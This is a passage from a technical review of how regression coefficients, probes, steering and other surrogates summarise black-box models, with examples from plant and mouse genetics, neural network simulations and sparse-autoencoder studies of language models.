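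Comparing the rankings is fairer because it shows how many causal variants each method finds at the same false positive rate. RATE still has an advantage under population structure in this comparison, so the advantage doesn't come from the cut-off alone. Association studies usually adjust for ancestry, but Crawford and colleagues gave none of the methods the principal components as extra variables. The Gaussian process adjusts for much of the ancestry automatically because its kernel measures how similar people's genotypes are. A linear mixed model does too, but they didn't test one.

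RATE also led when all genetic effects were additive, so its advantage probably comes from handling ancestry better rather than from finding interactions. When Winn-Nuñez and colleagues repeated the test with structure explaining at most 10% of the variance, RATE, GOALS and the single-SNP regressions were all competitive.

### Plants and mice

The plant data describe 403 inbred lines of *Arabidopsis thaliana*. After removing near-duplicates, Crawford and colleagues kept 524 of 1,028 genetic markers. Each of the six traits they analysed is the amount of one glucosinolate, a type of defence compound. For each trait, they selected markers once with RATE and once with single-marker regressions, then fitted a linear regression on each set of markers. The adjusted R² in the last column corrects for the number of markers, assuming that every regression used all 403 lines. In each pair, the value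 for RATE comes first.

| Trait | Markers selected | R² | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allyl | 64 / 61 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.63 / 0.62 |
| I3M | 130 / 75 | 0.47 / 0.35 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| MO4I3M | 165 / 99 | 0.57 / 0.45 | 0.27 / 0.27 |
| MSO4 | 117 / 100 | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.36 / 0.33 |
| MT8 | 85 / 71 | 0.61 / 0.53 | 0.51 / 0.43 |
| OHP3 | 96 / 98 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.43 / 0.43 |

Crawford and colleagues use the unadjusted R² to judge which method selects better markers, and RATE is ahead for every trait. But R² rises with the number of markers even if they are irrelevant. With 403 plants, 165 markers unrelated to the trait would give an R² of 0.41 on average. After adjusting R² for the number of markers, RATE has a clear advantage only for MT8.

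RATE selected between 12% and 31% of all markers, including 97% to 100% of those that the single-marker regressions found. This agreement is unsurprising because a separate analysis attributed most of the genetic variance in these traits to additive effects. Some of the top markers lie in genes with a known role, such as *GSTU20*, which is involved in making glucosinolates.

The mouse data, which the 2015 paper also analysed, are less additive. Pairwise and three-way interactions account for most of the genetic variance in body weight, HDL cholesterol and the percentage of CD8+ immune cells. RATE gave high scores to regions that earlier studies had linked to these traits, including part of chromosome 1 near *Ath-1*, a gene that affects HDL. Crawford and colleagues believe that modelling interactions and relatedness let RATE find regions that the single-SNP regressions missed. We can't tell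 from these data how much each contributed, and nobody knows the full set of causal variants.

Winn-Nuñez and colleagues later analysed the same three traits. RATE and GOALS shared nine of their ten top-ranked SNPs for CD8+ cells but only three for body weight. For HDL, the top ten from RATE lay mostly in two genes, while those from GOALS were spread over five chromosomes.

Ish-Horowicz and colleagues extended RATE to groups of variables by setting several coefficients to zero at once. They trained a network on the mouse data and scored 3,749 genes, each a group of SNPs, with a cut-off of 1/3,749. The method selected 49 genes for body mass index and 44 for HDL. A group-lasso surrogate selected 11 and 5 genes, and a random forest trained to imitate the network selected 33 and 24.

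The number of selected genes is weak evidence of accuracy, because some scores exceed this cut-off even in noise. The selected genes did overlap more than expected with genes that a public database lists for body mass index and HDL cholesterol, which is better evidence.

### Network simulations

To test RATE on neural networks, Ish-Horowicz and colleagues simulated 100 variables, of which 30 affected the outcome. All 30 had additive effects, and 10 of them also interacted with 10 others. Additive effects and interactions each explained 30% of the variance, and noise explained the rest. They generated 25 datasets at each sample size, from 3,000 to 100,000 observations, and trained the networks on 70% of each dataset.

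They calculated RATE from the covariance projection and compared it with importance scores from two tree-based models trained to mimic the network, a random forest and a gradient boosting machine. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen causal variable above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The table lists median results for three of the settings.

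| Outcome | Observations | RATE | Gradient boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Yes or no | 3,000 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Yes or no | 30,000 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

With 3,000 observations and a yes-or-no outcome, the network predicted poorly, so no method could recover the causal variables from it. With 10,000 or more observations, RATE and gradient boosting performed best.

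RATE's practical advantage is speed. Gradient boosting took about a hundred times as long, partly because Ish-Horowicz and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to choose among 30 versions of each mimic model, and RATE doesn't need this tuning.

In both this design and the chromosome 22 simulations, every causal variable has an additive effect of its own, so neither can be used to test whether RATE fails on variables that matter only through interactions. Both comparisons also omit a ranking of the same coefficients by absolute size. The results therefore support the combination of black box, projection and RATE, but they don't show that the divergence adds anything to the projection.

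### Film reviews and digits

Real data don't come with a list of causal variables to check a ranking against, so Ish-Horowicz and colleagues tested the rankings by shuffling variables' values among the test cases. They shuffled more and more variables, in ranked order, and recorded how quickly the network's accuracy fell. Accuracy should fall quickly if the ranking is good.

On 50,000 film reviews, with the frequencies of 1,000 words as inputs, the words that RATE and gradient boosting ranked highest affected accuracy much more than the words that the random forest ranked highest. The random forest imitated the network badly, with an R² of about 0.4 compared with 0.8 for gradient boosting, and it gave 918 of the 1,000 words an importance of zero.

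The digit test also included four methods based on gradients. The simplest calculates the derivative of the network's output with respect to each pixel and averages its absolute value over the images. In the task of telling handwritten zeros from ones, with 12,665 training images, all four made accuracy fall faster than RATE did. RATE performed about as well as the random forest, and gradient boosting performed worst.

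The linear summary did not do well here, even though the task is easy and a linear function can separate the two classes. One likely reason is that the covariance projection gives high values to pixels that merely correlate with the output. Shuffling such a pixel has little effect if the network relies on its neighbours instead.

The methods ranked differently on the harder task of separating even from odd digits, with 60,000 training images. RATE, gradient boosting and the average absolute gradient performed best, while the other three gradient methods did about as well as the random forest.

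## Regression coefficients and interventions on hidden features

Shuffling a pixel's values and running the network again is an intervention on an input. Researchers also intervene on hidden features by setting one to another value, letting the network compute the rest, and recording how much the output changes. Doing this for every hidden feature of a large network takes a lot of computation, so researchers may want to estimate the effect from a regression coefficient instead.

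In the last hidden layer, a feature's regression coefficient often equals the effect of intervening on it. The output is **f** = Zw, so raising hidden feature k by one while holding the others fixed changes the output by exactly wₖ. The regression coefficient is also wₖ if the columns of Z are linearly independent. In earlier layers, the rest of the network is usually non-linear, so no single set of weights describes it. In any layer, the data may also fail to separate the hidden features. For example, if two units always have the same activation, the pseudoinverse splits the coefficient equally between them, even if the output depends on only one of them.

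### Reading a factor and finding it

Researchers often use a *linear probe*, a linear model that predicts a known factor, such as the position of an object in a picture, from a network's activations. When a probe predicts well, they tend to conclude that the network represents the factor as a direction, and they may then push the activations along that direction to change the factor. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) test this conclusion in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* by also predicting the activations from the factor.

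Let C be a table of known factors with one column each, and centre the columns of C and Z. The usual, forward probe has coefficients Z†C. The reverse probe predicts the activations from the factors, with coefficients

W = C†Z.

This is the same calculation as the loadings X†Z, with known factors in place of the observed variables. The reverse R² is the share of the activations' total variance that it reproduces:

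reverse R² = ‖CC†Z‖² / ‖Z‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Kutluozen and colleagues write the formula with covariances. They need a pseudoinverse because 12 of the 32 stored factors in their main dataset never vary.

The two regressions can give very different results. If there are 100 independent hidden features, each with variance 1, and the first is the factor itself, the forward probe predicts the factor perfectly, but the factor explains only 1% of the total variance in the activations.

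The forward and reverse probes can also point in different directions. In the two-sensor example of Haufe and colleagues, with z₁ = s + d and z₂ = d, the forward probe for the factor s has weights (1, −1), but raising s by one moves the activations by (1, 0), the direction the reverse probe finds. Suppose the rest of the network computes z₁ + 5z₂. Raising s by one then raises the output by 1. If an analyst instead moves the activations along the forward probe's weights until the probe's reading rises by one, the activations change by (0.5, −0.5) and the output falls by 2.

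Kutluozen and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulation with two factors and a network of 1,024 units. They then tested it on DINOv3, a large image model trained without labels, using drawn scenes with four people and two animals. The factors were the 12 position coordinates of these figures.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 |
| Simulation, trained to report the factors | 1.00 | 0.78 |
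| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DINOv3, untrained | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| DINOv3, trained | 0.88 | 0.18 |

The forward probe can't distinguish the three simulated networks. For the untrained DINOv3, the forward value depends on the probe's ridge penalty. A better-chosen penalty raises the value to 0.66, which makes the forward gap between the trained and untrained versions look much smaller than the reverse gap.

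A reverse R² of 0.18 is better than it looks, because 12 factors can't explain more of the variance in the activations than the 12 largest principal components do. That ceiling was 0.61 in one of the two drawing styles, where the trained model reached 35% of it and the untrained model 5%. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models had higher forward R² (from 0.855 to 0.914) and lower reverse R² (from 0.257 to 0.169), so a factor can be easier to read from a larger model's activations while accounting for less of their variance.

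A direction with little variance can still have a large effect on the output, so a low reverse R² doesn't rule out that the network uses the factor. Kutluozen and colleagues expect that pushing activations along such directions will work on familiar inputs but less well on unfamiliar ones, but they didn't test this. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), Roy, Misra and colleagues intervened by setting single latent variables to fixed values in six kinds of autoencoder. Within each dataset, models whose latent variables corresponded more cleanly to known factors tended to show smaller effects on the reconstruction. The comparison uses average effects per model, so it is only weak evidence about any particular latent variable.

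### Functions that agree on all the data

Two hidden features that always move together cause a more basic problem than a coefficient split between them. Suppose z₁ = z₂ for every input, and consider the functions

fₜ = z₂ + t(z₁ − z₂),

one for each number t. The bracket is zero for every input, so all these functions have the same outputs on all the data. Any statistic based on activations and outputs is therefore also the same. Regressing the output on z₁ alone gives a slope of 1. However, raising z₁ by one with z₂ held fixed changes fₜ by t, which could be 0, 1 or −100. Only the effect of raising both by one is the same for every t, because that change stays on the line where the data lie.

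Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* The differences between observed activations span some space of directions. If an intervention's average change lies outside that space, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, unless the analyst restricts the possible functions from activations to outputs. This limit applies to what can be established from activations and outputs alone. Anyone who has the network can still run it with the change or compute its gradient.

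Guo and colleagues apply this to *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Each direction has a level, called a latent, which is zero for most inputs. Researchers commonly look for latents that rise and fall with some behaviour. They then *steer* the model by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations, or *ablate* the latent by setting it to zero.

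Guo and colleagues compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length. No group they evaluated had more than 11 prompts, so the observed differences spanned at most 10 of the space's thousands of dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside them. This is expected with so few prompts and, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't show that activations in general stay within so few dimensions. Their measurements of actual effects are better evidence that the problem matters.

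### How far off the coefficients are

Even when the data cover the relevant directions, a regression coefficient can differ from the effect of a small change for three reasons. Guo and colleagues prove that the terms for these reasons add up exactly to the difference.

A regression slope can differ from the effect of an intervention for two reasons. First, if the output is a curved function of the feature, the slope across prompts need not equal the average of the slopes at individual prompts. The two are equal for normally distributed activations, by Stein's lemma. Second, other hidden features vary with the chosen one across prompts but stay fixed when an analyst changes it alone. The second reason accounts for the whole difference between the slope of 1 and the effect of 0 in the example with z₁ = z₂ and t = 0.

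The third reason applies to ablation, where the size of the change differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose a latent's level is 2 on a tenth of prompts and 0 on the rest, and the output's slope in that latent is 1 where it is active and 0 elsewhere. Ablating the latent lowers the output by 0.2 on average, but multiplying the average level (0.2) by the average slope (0.1) gives only 0.02.

The experiments cover four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic. The first column of results gives the median size of the average gradient along a latent's direction, as a percentage of the regression coefficient. The other two columns show how often each method correctly predicted the sign of the effect when Guo and colleagues ablated a single latent.

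| Model | Gradient / coefficient | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The coefficients appear to do worse than chance partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The regression uses only the activations at the last position of the prompt, and many latents are active only at earlier positions. For about a third of the selected latents in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the regression predicted almost no effect although the gradient showed one.

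The coefficients also predicted the effects of steering poorly. When Guo and colleagues chose latents for their large coefficients and steered by a small amount, the median coefficient was between about 130 and 400 times the actual response per unit. The gradient matched that response almost exactly, but it is a local measure. When they steered by five times a latent's highest observed level, the actual response differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half in most cases.

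### When part of a state does more than the whole

An analyst could skip regression and train a direction on the effects of interventions. Distributed alignment search, for example, runs a model on two inputs and copies part of an internal state from the second run into the first. It adjusts the direction that defines this part until the first run's output fits the second input. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares this with copying the whole state, which requires no training, and finds that, surprisingly, copying only the part often has the larger effect.

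Their two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Between the two inputs, the state changes by Δ = (1, 0), and the output has gradient w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state changes the output by w·Δ = 1. Copying only the part along a direction d of length one changes it by

(w·d)(d·Δ).

If d is halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5° to each, the effect is 1.307 × 0.924 = 1.207. The copied part moves the state by (0.854, 0.354), although the real inputs don't differ in the second coordinate. The remaining part moves that coordinate back by 0.354 and has an effect of −0.207, so the two effects add up to 1. If w is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole state has no effect, but copying along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5.

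The largest possible excess depends on the angle θ between the average change in the state and the direction the output reads. If all pairs of inputs share that second direction, the best single direction has an effect of

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times that of the whole state, as long as the output is close to linear. This gives 1.207 for 45°. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle just before the output was 79.7°, for which the formula gives 3.3.

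Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the effects of trained directions with the effect of copying the whole state in 14 language models. Just before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as switching the input. Directions trained with the usual objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect, exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Their median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to match the effect of switching the input, the median result was within 3% of that target.

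In six smaller models, intervening on the trained direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output even though copying the whole state there had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with one other location. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of switching the input. The intervention does change the output, but the size of the effect partly reflects what the analyst trained the direction to do, so a larger effect is not by itself better evidence that the network uses that direction.

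### Random concepts that predict well

A *concept bottleneck* is meant to make hidden features readable by naming them. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) studies a version in which a trained image network stays fixed. A projection turns the network's activations into scores for concepts such as "striped", and a simple classifier predicts the image's class from these scores alone. Each concept has a coefficient for each class. It seems natural to trust the concept names if the classifier is accurate.

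However, random scores can work just as well. Suppose the activations a lie in a subspace of m dimensions, so that a = Bv, where the columns of B form a basis and v contains m numbers. Let P be a matrix of random normal numbers with at least m rows, and let the "concept" scores be

q = Pa = PBv.

With probability one, PB has full column rank, so the pseudoinverse recovers v = (PB)†q exactly, and therefore

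a = B(PB)†q.

The random concepts are named mixtures of hidden features, as in the remixing described earlier. If the original network computes its class scores as Ma, a linear classifier with weights MB(PB)† computes the same scores from these concepts. For example, if the activations always have the form (v, 2v), the meaningless score 3a₁ − a₂ equals v, which is enough to recover both activations.

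The exact result requires a linear subspace, which is an idealization. In experiments on three kinds of image data, the accuracy of random concepts approached that of the original network as the number of concepts grew. Concepts trained to be meaningful did only slightly better than the same number of random ones.

Schmalwasser and colleagues then used simple drawn shapes whose true concepts they knew. They compared a classifier trained on the concept scores with a fixed rule that would be correct if the scores meant what their names suggest. Guessing among the 36 classes would be right about 3% of the time.

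| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, different kind of image | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| CLIP, an image and text model | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier was almost perfectly accurate in every row, so its accuracy didn't indicate a problem. Even concept accuracy can be misleading: Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present, but this probably lowers accuracy only slightly when most concepts are absent from most images.

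In such a model, the coefficients perfectly predict the effects of interventions on the scores, because the classifier is linear. But the coefficient of "striped" doesn't predict the effect of adding stripes to the picture, since the score may have little to do with stripes.

### Features that are circles

Some hidden features don't fit a single direction at all. Engels and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and that the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic. The basic geometry is easy to work out for an ideal circle, where day k, from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, has the two hidden features

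(cos θ, sin θ), with θ = 2πk/7.

The pair (cos θ, sin θ) determines the day exactly, but a linear probe for the day's number k has an R² of only 0.66, because Sunday and Monday are adjacent on the circle while their numbers differ by six. Predicting the pair linearly from k gives an R² of 0.33, with a ceiling of 0.5. If the analyst uses cos θ and sin θ as the two known factors instead of k, both R² values are 1. Kutluozen and colleagues warn that their measures give low scores to factors that a network encodes faithfully along a curve. On two of the six combinations of model and standard benchmark they tested, the way they coded the factors determined whether the trained or the untrained network scored higher.

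Interventions fail in a similar way. A small push of size ε in a fixed direction, at angle φ, changes the angle of a day by about

ε·sin(φ − θ),

which averages to zero over the seven days. Pushing along the second axis, for instance, moves Sunday, Monday and Tuesday later in the week and the other four days earlier. So no direction means "one day later". That change is a rotation of both hidden features by 51°, and its effect on each one depends on the current day. Replacing both features by their averages doesn't give a neutral day either, because it puts the state at the centre of the circle, where no day lies.

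### Read-outs that did predict effects

The best evidence for simple linear directions comes from the same experiments by Tanyel and Ayvaz. At each location, they averaged the activations for each of two classes of input, such as sentences with singular and plural subjects, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. This requires only activations and class labels, with no training on effects. Excluding one task where class and answer don't correspond, copying the part of the state along this direction had 0.88 times the effect of copying the whole state, summed over all locations. The ratio was 0.93 for the average gradient and 2.11 for the direction halfway between the two, which is the excess described above.

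Tanyel and Ayvaz found similar evidence when they re-analysed CausalGym, a benchmark for locating features in language models. Its code had swapped the positions of the two inputs, which affected 19 of 29 tasks. After they corrected this, interventions using linear probes or differences of averages had nearly the same effect on those tasks as copying the whole state.

These results are consistent with those of Guo and colleagues. Copying a state along a direction uses a change that actually occurs between two inputs, so the analyst only needs to get the direction right. Guo and colleagues used a regression slope to predict the size of the effect as well, for changes that leave most other hidden features as they were.

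Activations can also help rank hidden features. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder in two ways, using questions about short texts that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly. One ranking used only each latent's average activation, and the other multiplied the activation by the gradient of the output. They then set the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked latents to zero and counted how many answers were still exactly right.

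| Latents set to zero | Ranked by activation | Ranked with gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Top 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Top half | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| Bottom half | 98.4% | 98.2% |

"Half" here means half the number of latents active at the last position. The activation ranking clearly separates latents that matter from those that don't, but it is much worse at finding the few that matter most.

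Guo and colleagues chose up to ten latents per task and measured how much ablating them together changed the output on new prompts. In all four models, latents chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or regression coefficient. Latents chosen by a more elaborate importance score, which allows for correlated activations but uses no gradients, had smaller effects than the gradient-chosen latents in three models and larger effects in Gemma-2-2B.

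## Checks on a surrogate and richer summaries

An analyst can test a linear surrogate without collecting new outcomes, because the black box gives an output for any input. Each check below misses some problems, so a coefficient that passes only one may still be misleading.

### Fidelity on new inputs

Woody, Carvalho and Murray (2019), in *Model interpretation through lower-dimensional posterior summarization*, treat the effect size analog as one case of a general method: fit the most accurate model available, then summarize it with something simpler. They measure the quality of a summary g at chosen inputs x̃ᵢ by

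R² = 1 − Σ[f(x̃ᵢ) − g(x̃ᵢ)]² / Σ[f(x̃ᵢ) − f̄]²,

where f̄ is the average of f over those inputs. This is the fidelity. At inputs that played no part in fitting the surrogate, it can fall below zero, which means that the surrogate predicts the black box worse than a constant would.

Testing the surrogate on new inputs matters most when the table has more features than samples, because the surrogate then fits the sample exactly. With 500 people and 2,000 independent SNPs, its fidelity for new people is only about n/p, or 0.25, even if the black box is exactly linear, because the pseudoinverse recovers only part of the coefficients. If half of the variance of f is non-linear and behaves like noise, the fidelity is about −0.04.

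Refitting the surrogate on more people can raise a low fidelity. These can include people with no recorded trait, because the fit uses only genotypes and the black box's outputs. Refitted on 20,000 such people, the surrogate would match the linear black box exactly and reach a fidelity of about 0.44 for the half-linear one, close to the maximum of 0.5.

High fidelity does not guarantee reliable coefficients, as the near-duplicate variables showed, and the value applies only to inputs like those tested.

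Woody and colleagues add a measure that involves the outcomes:

φ = √(average of [yᵢ − g(x̃ᵢ)]²)/σ − 1,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Loosely, replacing the black box with the summary widens prediction intervals by a proportion φ. In noisy data, φ can look reassuring when the surrogate is poor. If f explains 30% of a trait's variance and the surrogate reproduces half of f, the intervals for new people widen by only 10%.

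### What the residual contains

The residual (I − XX†)**f** is the part of the black box that the surrogate misses. Let Q be a table of the variables' squares and products, and include a column of ones in X. The coefficients of the squares and products are then

γ = [(I − XX†)Q]†**f**.

A bad result is a γ that explains much of the residual's variance.

The formula removes the linear part of both Q and **f**. Winn-Nuñez and colleagues instead regress the residual on the raw squares, which can understate the curvature. (Their printed formula also lacks an X in the projection.) If f = x² and x is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, the raw square gets a coefficient of 0.33 and explains a third of the variance in the residual. Once its linear part is removed, the square gets the correct coefficient of 1 and explains all of that variance.

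This test misses other kinds of curvature. For f = x³ with standard normal x, the surrogate leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, but the residual is uncorrelated with x². The number of columns is also an obstacle, growing from 325 squares and products for 25 variables to about two million for 2,000.

Woody and colleagues suggest plotting the residuals or fitting a single regression tree to them. Fitting a tree does not require listing the product terms, but the tree is built one split at a time and can miss a balanced interaction. In the four-observation table with f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂, the residual is 3x₁x₂. Its average is zero on both sides of any first split, so no first split improves the fit.

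In a wide table the sample residual is zero, so the analyst has to use residuals at new inputs. Shrinkage of the coefficients adds a linear part to these residuals, and the analyst should remove it first.

### Refitting with other weights

Another way to look for non-linearity is to give the observations weights wᵢ and recompute the coefficients,

β̃(w) = (W^½X)†W^½**f**,

where W is the diagonal matrix of weights. The black box stays as it is, so this takes little time. A fitted function contains no noise. If it is linear and the weighted columns of X are linearly independent, the coefficients are therefore the same for every choice of weights, and any movement reveals curvature or an interaction.

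For f = x² with standard normal x, the overall slope is zero, but it is 2.2 for positive inputs and −2.2 for negative ones. In the four-observation table, the coefficient of x₁ is 5 where x₂ is 1 and −1 where x₂ is −1. Splitting a large dataset randomly in half would reveal neither pattern, because each half has nearly the same distribution of inputs as the whole. The analyst therefore has to split the data by the values of a variable, or reweight it towards another population of interest. In wide tables this check is uninformative, since the coefficients change with the sample even if the black box is linear.

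If the coefficients change, separate surrogates for separate groups may describe the model better than a single one. Woody and colleagues use such local summaries to show how the factors that determine predicted house prices vary across California.

### Where the coefficients come from

The singular values of X determine how sensitive the coefficients are to changes in **f**. Adding a vector **e** to **f** changes the coefficient vector by at most ‖**e**‖/s, where s is the smallest non-zero singular value. Examining each pattern separately is more informative. Observation pattern uₖ, with singular value sₖ, adds (uₖ·**f**)² to the surrogate's sum of squares and (uₖ·**f**)²/sₖ² to the squared length of the coefficient vector. If a pattern adds little to the fit but much to the coefficients, small changes in **f** along that pattern can change the coefficients greatly.

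In the earlier near-duplicate example, a small remainder changed the coefficients from (1, 0) to (2, −1). The pattern x₁ − x₂ accounts for 90% of the squared length of the new coefficients but less than 0.5% of the variance of f.

Singular values describe only linear relations among the inputs, so they do not show the dependence in the earlier example, where x₁ = x₂² − 1 + e and the black box computes x₂². Regressing each variable on the squares and products of the others would reveal it, with an R² of 0.5 for x₁. A simpler test is to change only x₁ and run the black box again. The output does not change, even though the surrogate gives x₁ a coefficient of 0.5.

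### Three kinds of uncertainty

Suppose x is standard normal and a model with terms x and x² has learned f = x + x² from outcomes with noise variance 1. The best linear approximation to f has a slope of 1. An analyst might be uncertain about which function the data support, how the slope depends on the inputs sampled, or how far f is from any straight line.

| Quantity | 100 observations | 10,000 observations |
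|---|---|---|
| Spread of the slope over posterior draws of f | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Spread of the slope over new samples of inputs | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Standard deviation of f around its best line | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Posterior draws of X†**f** capture only the top row of the table, and the resampling of observations described earlier captures only the second. To include both, the analyst can resample the observations again for each posterior draw, which gives a spread of about 0.33 with 100 observations. More data does not reduce the distance between f and the line, so the analyst should report that distance next to the coefficient, either as a standard deviation or as the fidelity of 0.33.

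Woody and colleagues also compute the fidelity for every posterior draw, which gives a distribution of fidelities. Computing it only for the average function can hide a poor fit to the individual draws. For example, if half the draws are 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ and half are 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂, their average is 2x₁. A linear surrogate matches that average perfectly, but the fidelity for each draw is 0.31.

They also show how to simplify a summary without using the outcomes twice. In data on US crime with 47 observations and 15 variables, they fitted a Bayesian linear model to all the variables, then looked for smaller sets that reproduced its predictions. Six variables were enough for an R² of about 95% and prediction intervals about 5% wider. For a chosen set S, they converted every posterior draw β into

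β_S = (X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹X_SᵀXβ.

Refitting the model to the outcomes using only the six variables gave narrower intervals, but these leave out the uncertainty about which variables belong in the model. Woody and colleagues call this second use of the data "posterior hacking".

Dropping a variable can still change what the remaining coefficients mean. Two variables in the crime data, Po1 and Po2, are highly correlated, and in the full model each coefficient's posterior had one peak near zero and another away from it. Dropping Po2 from the summary removed Po1's peak near zero. Woody and colleagues describe this as a gain in power. The coefficient of Po1 also measures something different, because it now includes the effect that the two variables shared.

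For the pseudoinverse, averaging the projected draws gives the same result as projecting the average function. This is generally not true for summaries with a penalty, such as the lasso. *Lower-dimensional posterior density and cluster summaries for overparameterized Bayesian models* (2025) extends the approach to probability densities and also distinguishes the best single summary from the distribution of summaries.

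### GOALS: shifting one variable

The most direct test of a coefficient is to change its variable and record what the black box does. GOALS, short for "global and local score", turns this test into a summary. It adds a constant ξ to variable j for every observation, re-evaluates the model, and computes

δᵢⱼ = f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ + ξeⱼ),

where eⱼ is 1 for variable j and 0 elsewhere. The values for individual observations are local scores, and their average is the global score. With this order of subtraction, a variable that raises the output gets a negative score. Reversing the sign and dividing by ξ gives an average change per unit to compare with β̃ⱼ, and for very small ξ this is the average derivative.

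For a Gaussian process, the posterior mean of the scores is

(K − Bⱼᵀ)(K + τ²I)⁻¹y,

where Bⱼ contains the kernel similarities between the original and the shifted inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, each entry of Bⱼ is the matching entry of K times a factor that depends only on ξ and the two observations' values of variable j. The analyst therefore inverts one matrix for all the variables.

The next table shows what the shift detects for independent standard normal inputs and ξ = 1, with the sign reversed so that an increase is positive.

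| Function and shifted variable | Coefficient | Average change | Standard deviation of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, shifting x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁², shifting x₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁³, shifting x₁ | 3 | 4 | 5.2 |
| x₁x₂, shifting x₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average change detects the square only because the shift is large. Per unit of shift, it equals ξ, so it vanishes as the shift shrinks. Like the coefficient, it misses the product, because the individual changes per unit equal x₂ and average to zero. The standard deviation of the changes detects both the square and the product, so analysts should report it with the average.

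In theory, then, the average change should be close to zero for variables that act only through products. Yet in the 25-variable simulations described earlier, Winn-Nuñez and colleagues found that the global score separated causal from irrelevant variables better than RATE when some variables acted only in this way. They counted every score above zero as a detection, and this lenient rule for a continuous score may explain why GOALS missed so few causal variables. They also report slightly more false discoveries.

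In simulations with 5,747 real SNPs, GOALS ranked the causal variants better than the lasso, the elastic net and three tree-based methods in every scenario. The results were almost identical for values of ξ from 0.05 to 2. We would expect this if the fitted function was nearly linear, as Gaussian-kernel models with thousands of variables tend to be, so it doesn't show that the choice of ξ is unimportant for curved functions.

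Local scores contain information that no global coefficient can. In another simulation, one variable had an effect in only half of the population, and its local scores formed separate clusters. SHAP, a method that explains individual predictions with Shapley values, separated the halves less clearly. Both methods can separate the halves only to the extent that the model's inputs distinguish them.

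Winn-Nuñez and colleagues also compared local scores between cages in data on 1,814 mice. The two top-ranked SNPs for HDL cholesterol had very different scores in different cages. They suggest this may be because access to food and water varied. But the Gaussian process used genotypes as its inputs, so two genetically identical mice would get the same score in any cage. Differences in ancestry between cages are a more direct explanation.

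GOALS scored all 10,227 SNPs, whereas SHAP was so slow that Winn-Nuñez and colleagues restricted it to one chromosome per trait. Even then, SHAP took about 8 hours for 372 SNPs and 23 hours for 758.

GOALS has no established cut-off for selecting variables, and a score doesn't show whether a linear effect or an interaction produced it. In the supplement's formula for linear models, a misplaced transpose also makes each observation's score proportional to its own value of the variable. The score should be the same for every observation, −ξ times the coefficient.

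The shifted inputs can be unrealistic too. For a variant with frequency 0.05, one standard deviation is 0.31 of a copy, so shifting a person with one copy gives an impossible 1.31 copies. If two SNPs are always identical, shifting only one creates a combination absent from the data. Far from the data, a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean, and a neural network's predictions may be almost arbitrary. The scores can therefore reflect model behaviour that the training outcomes never constrained.

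### Accumulated local effects

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, reduce this problem with a four-step method that makes only small changes.

1. Divide the range of variable j into K intervals with about the same number of observations in each.
2. For each observation, set variable j to the upper and then the lower end of its interval, leave the other variables alone, and record the difference in f.
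3. Average the differences within each interval and add up the averages from left to right, which produces a curve.
4. Take the variance of the curve over the observations as the variable's main-effect importance.

Averaging removes interactions, so Zhu and Apley also define a total importance. Instead of averaging in step 3, they chain individual differences, one from each interval, into about n/K curves. The total importance is the variance of all these curves together. It is never smaller than the main-effect importance, and the two are equal only if the variable has no interactions.

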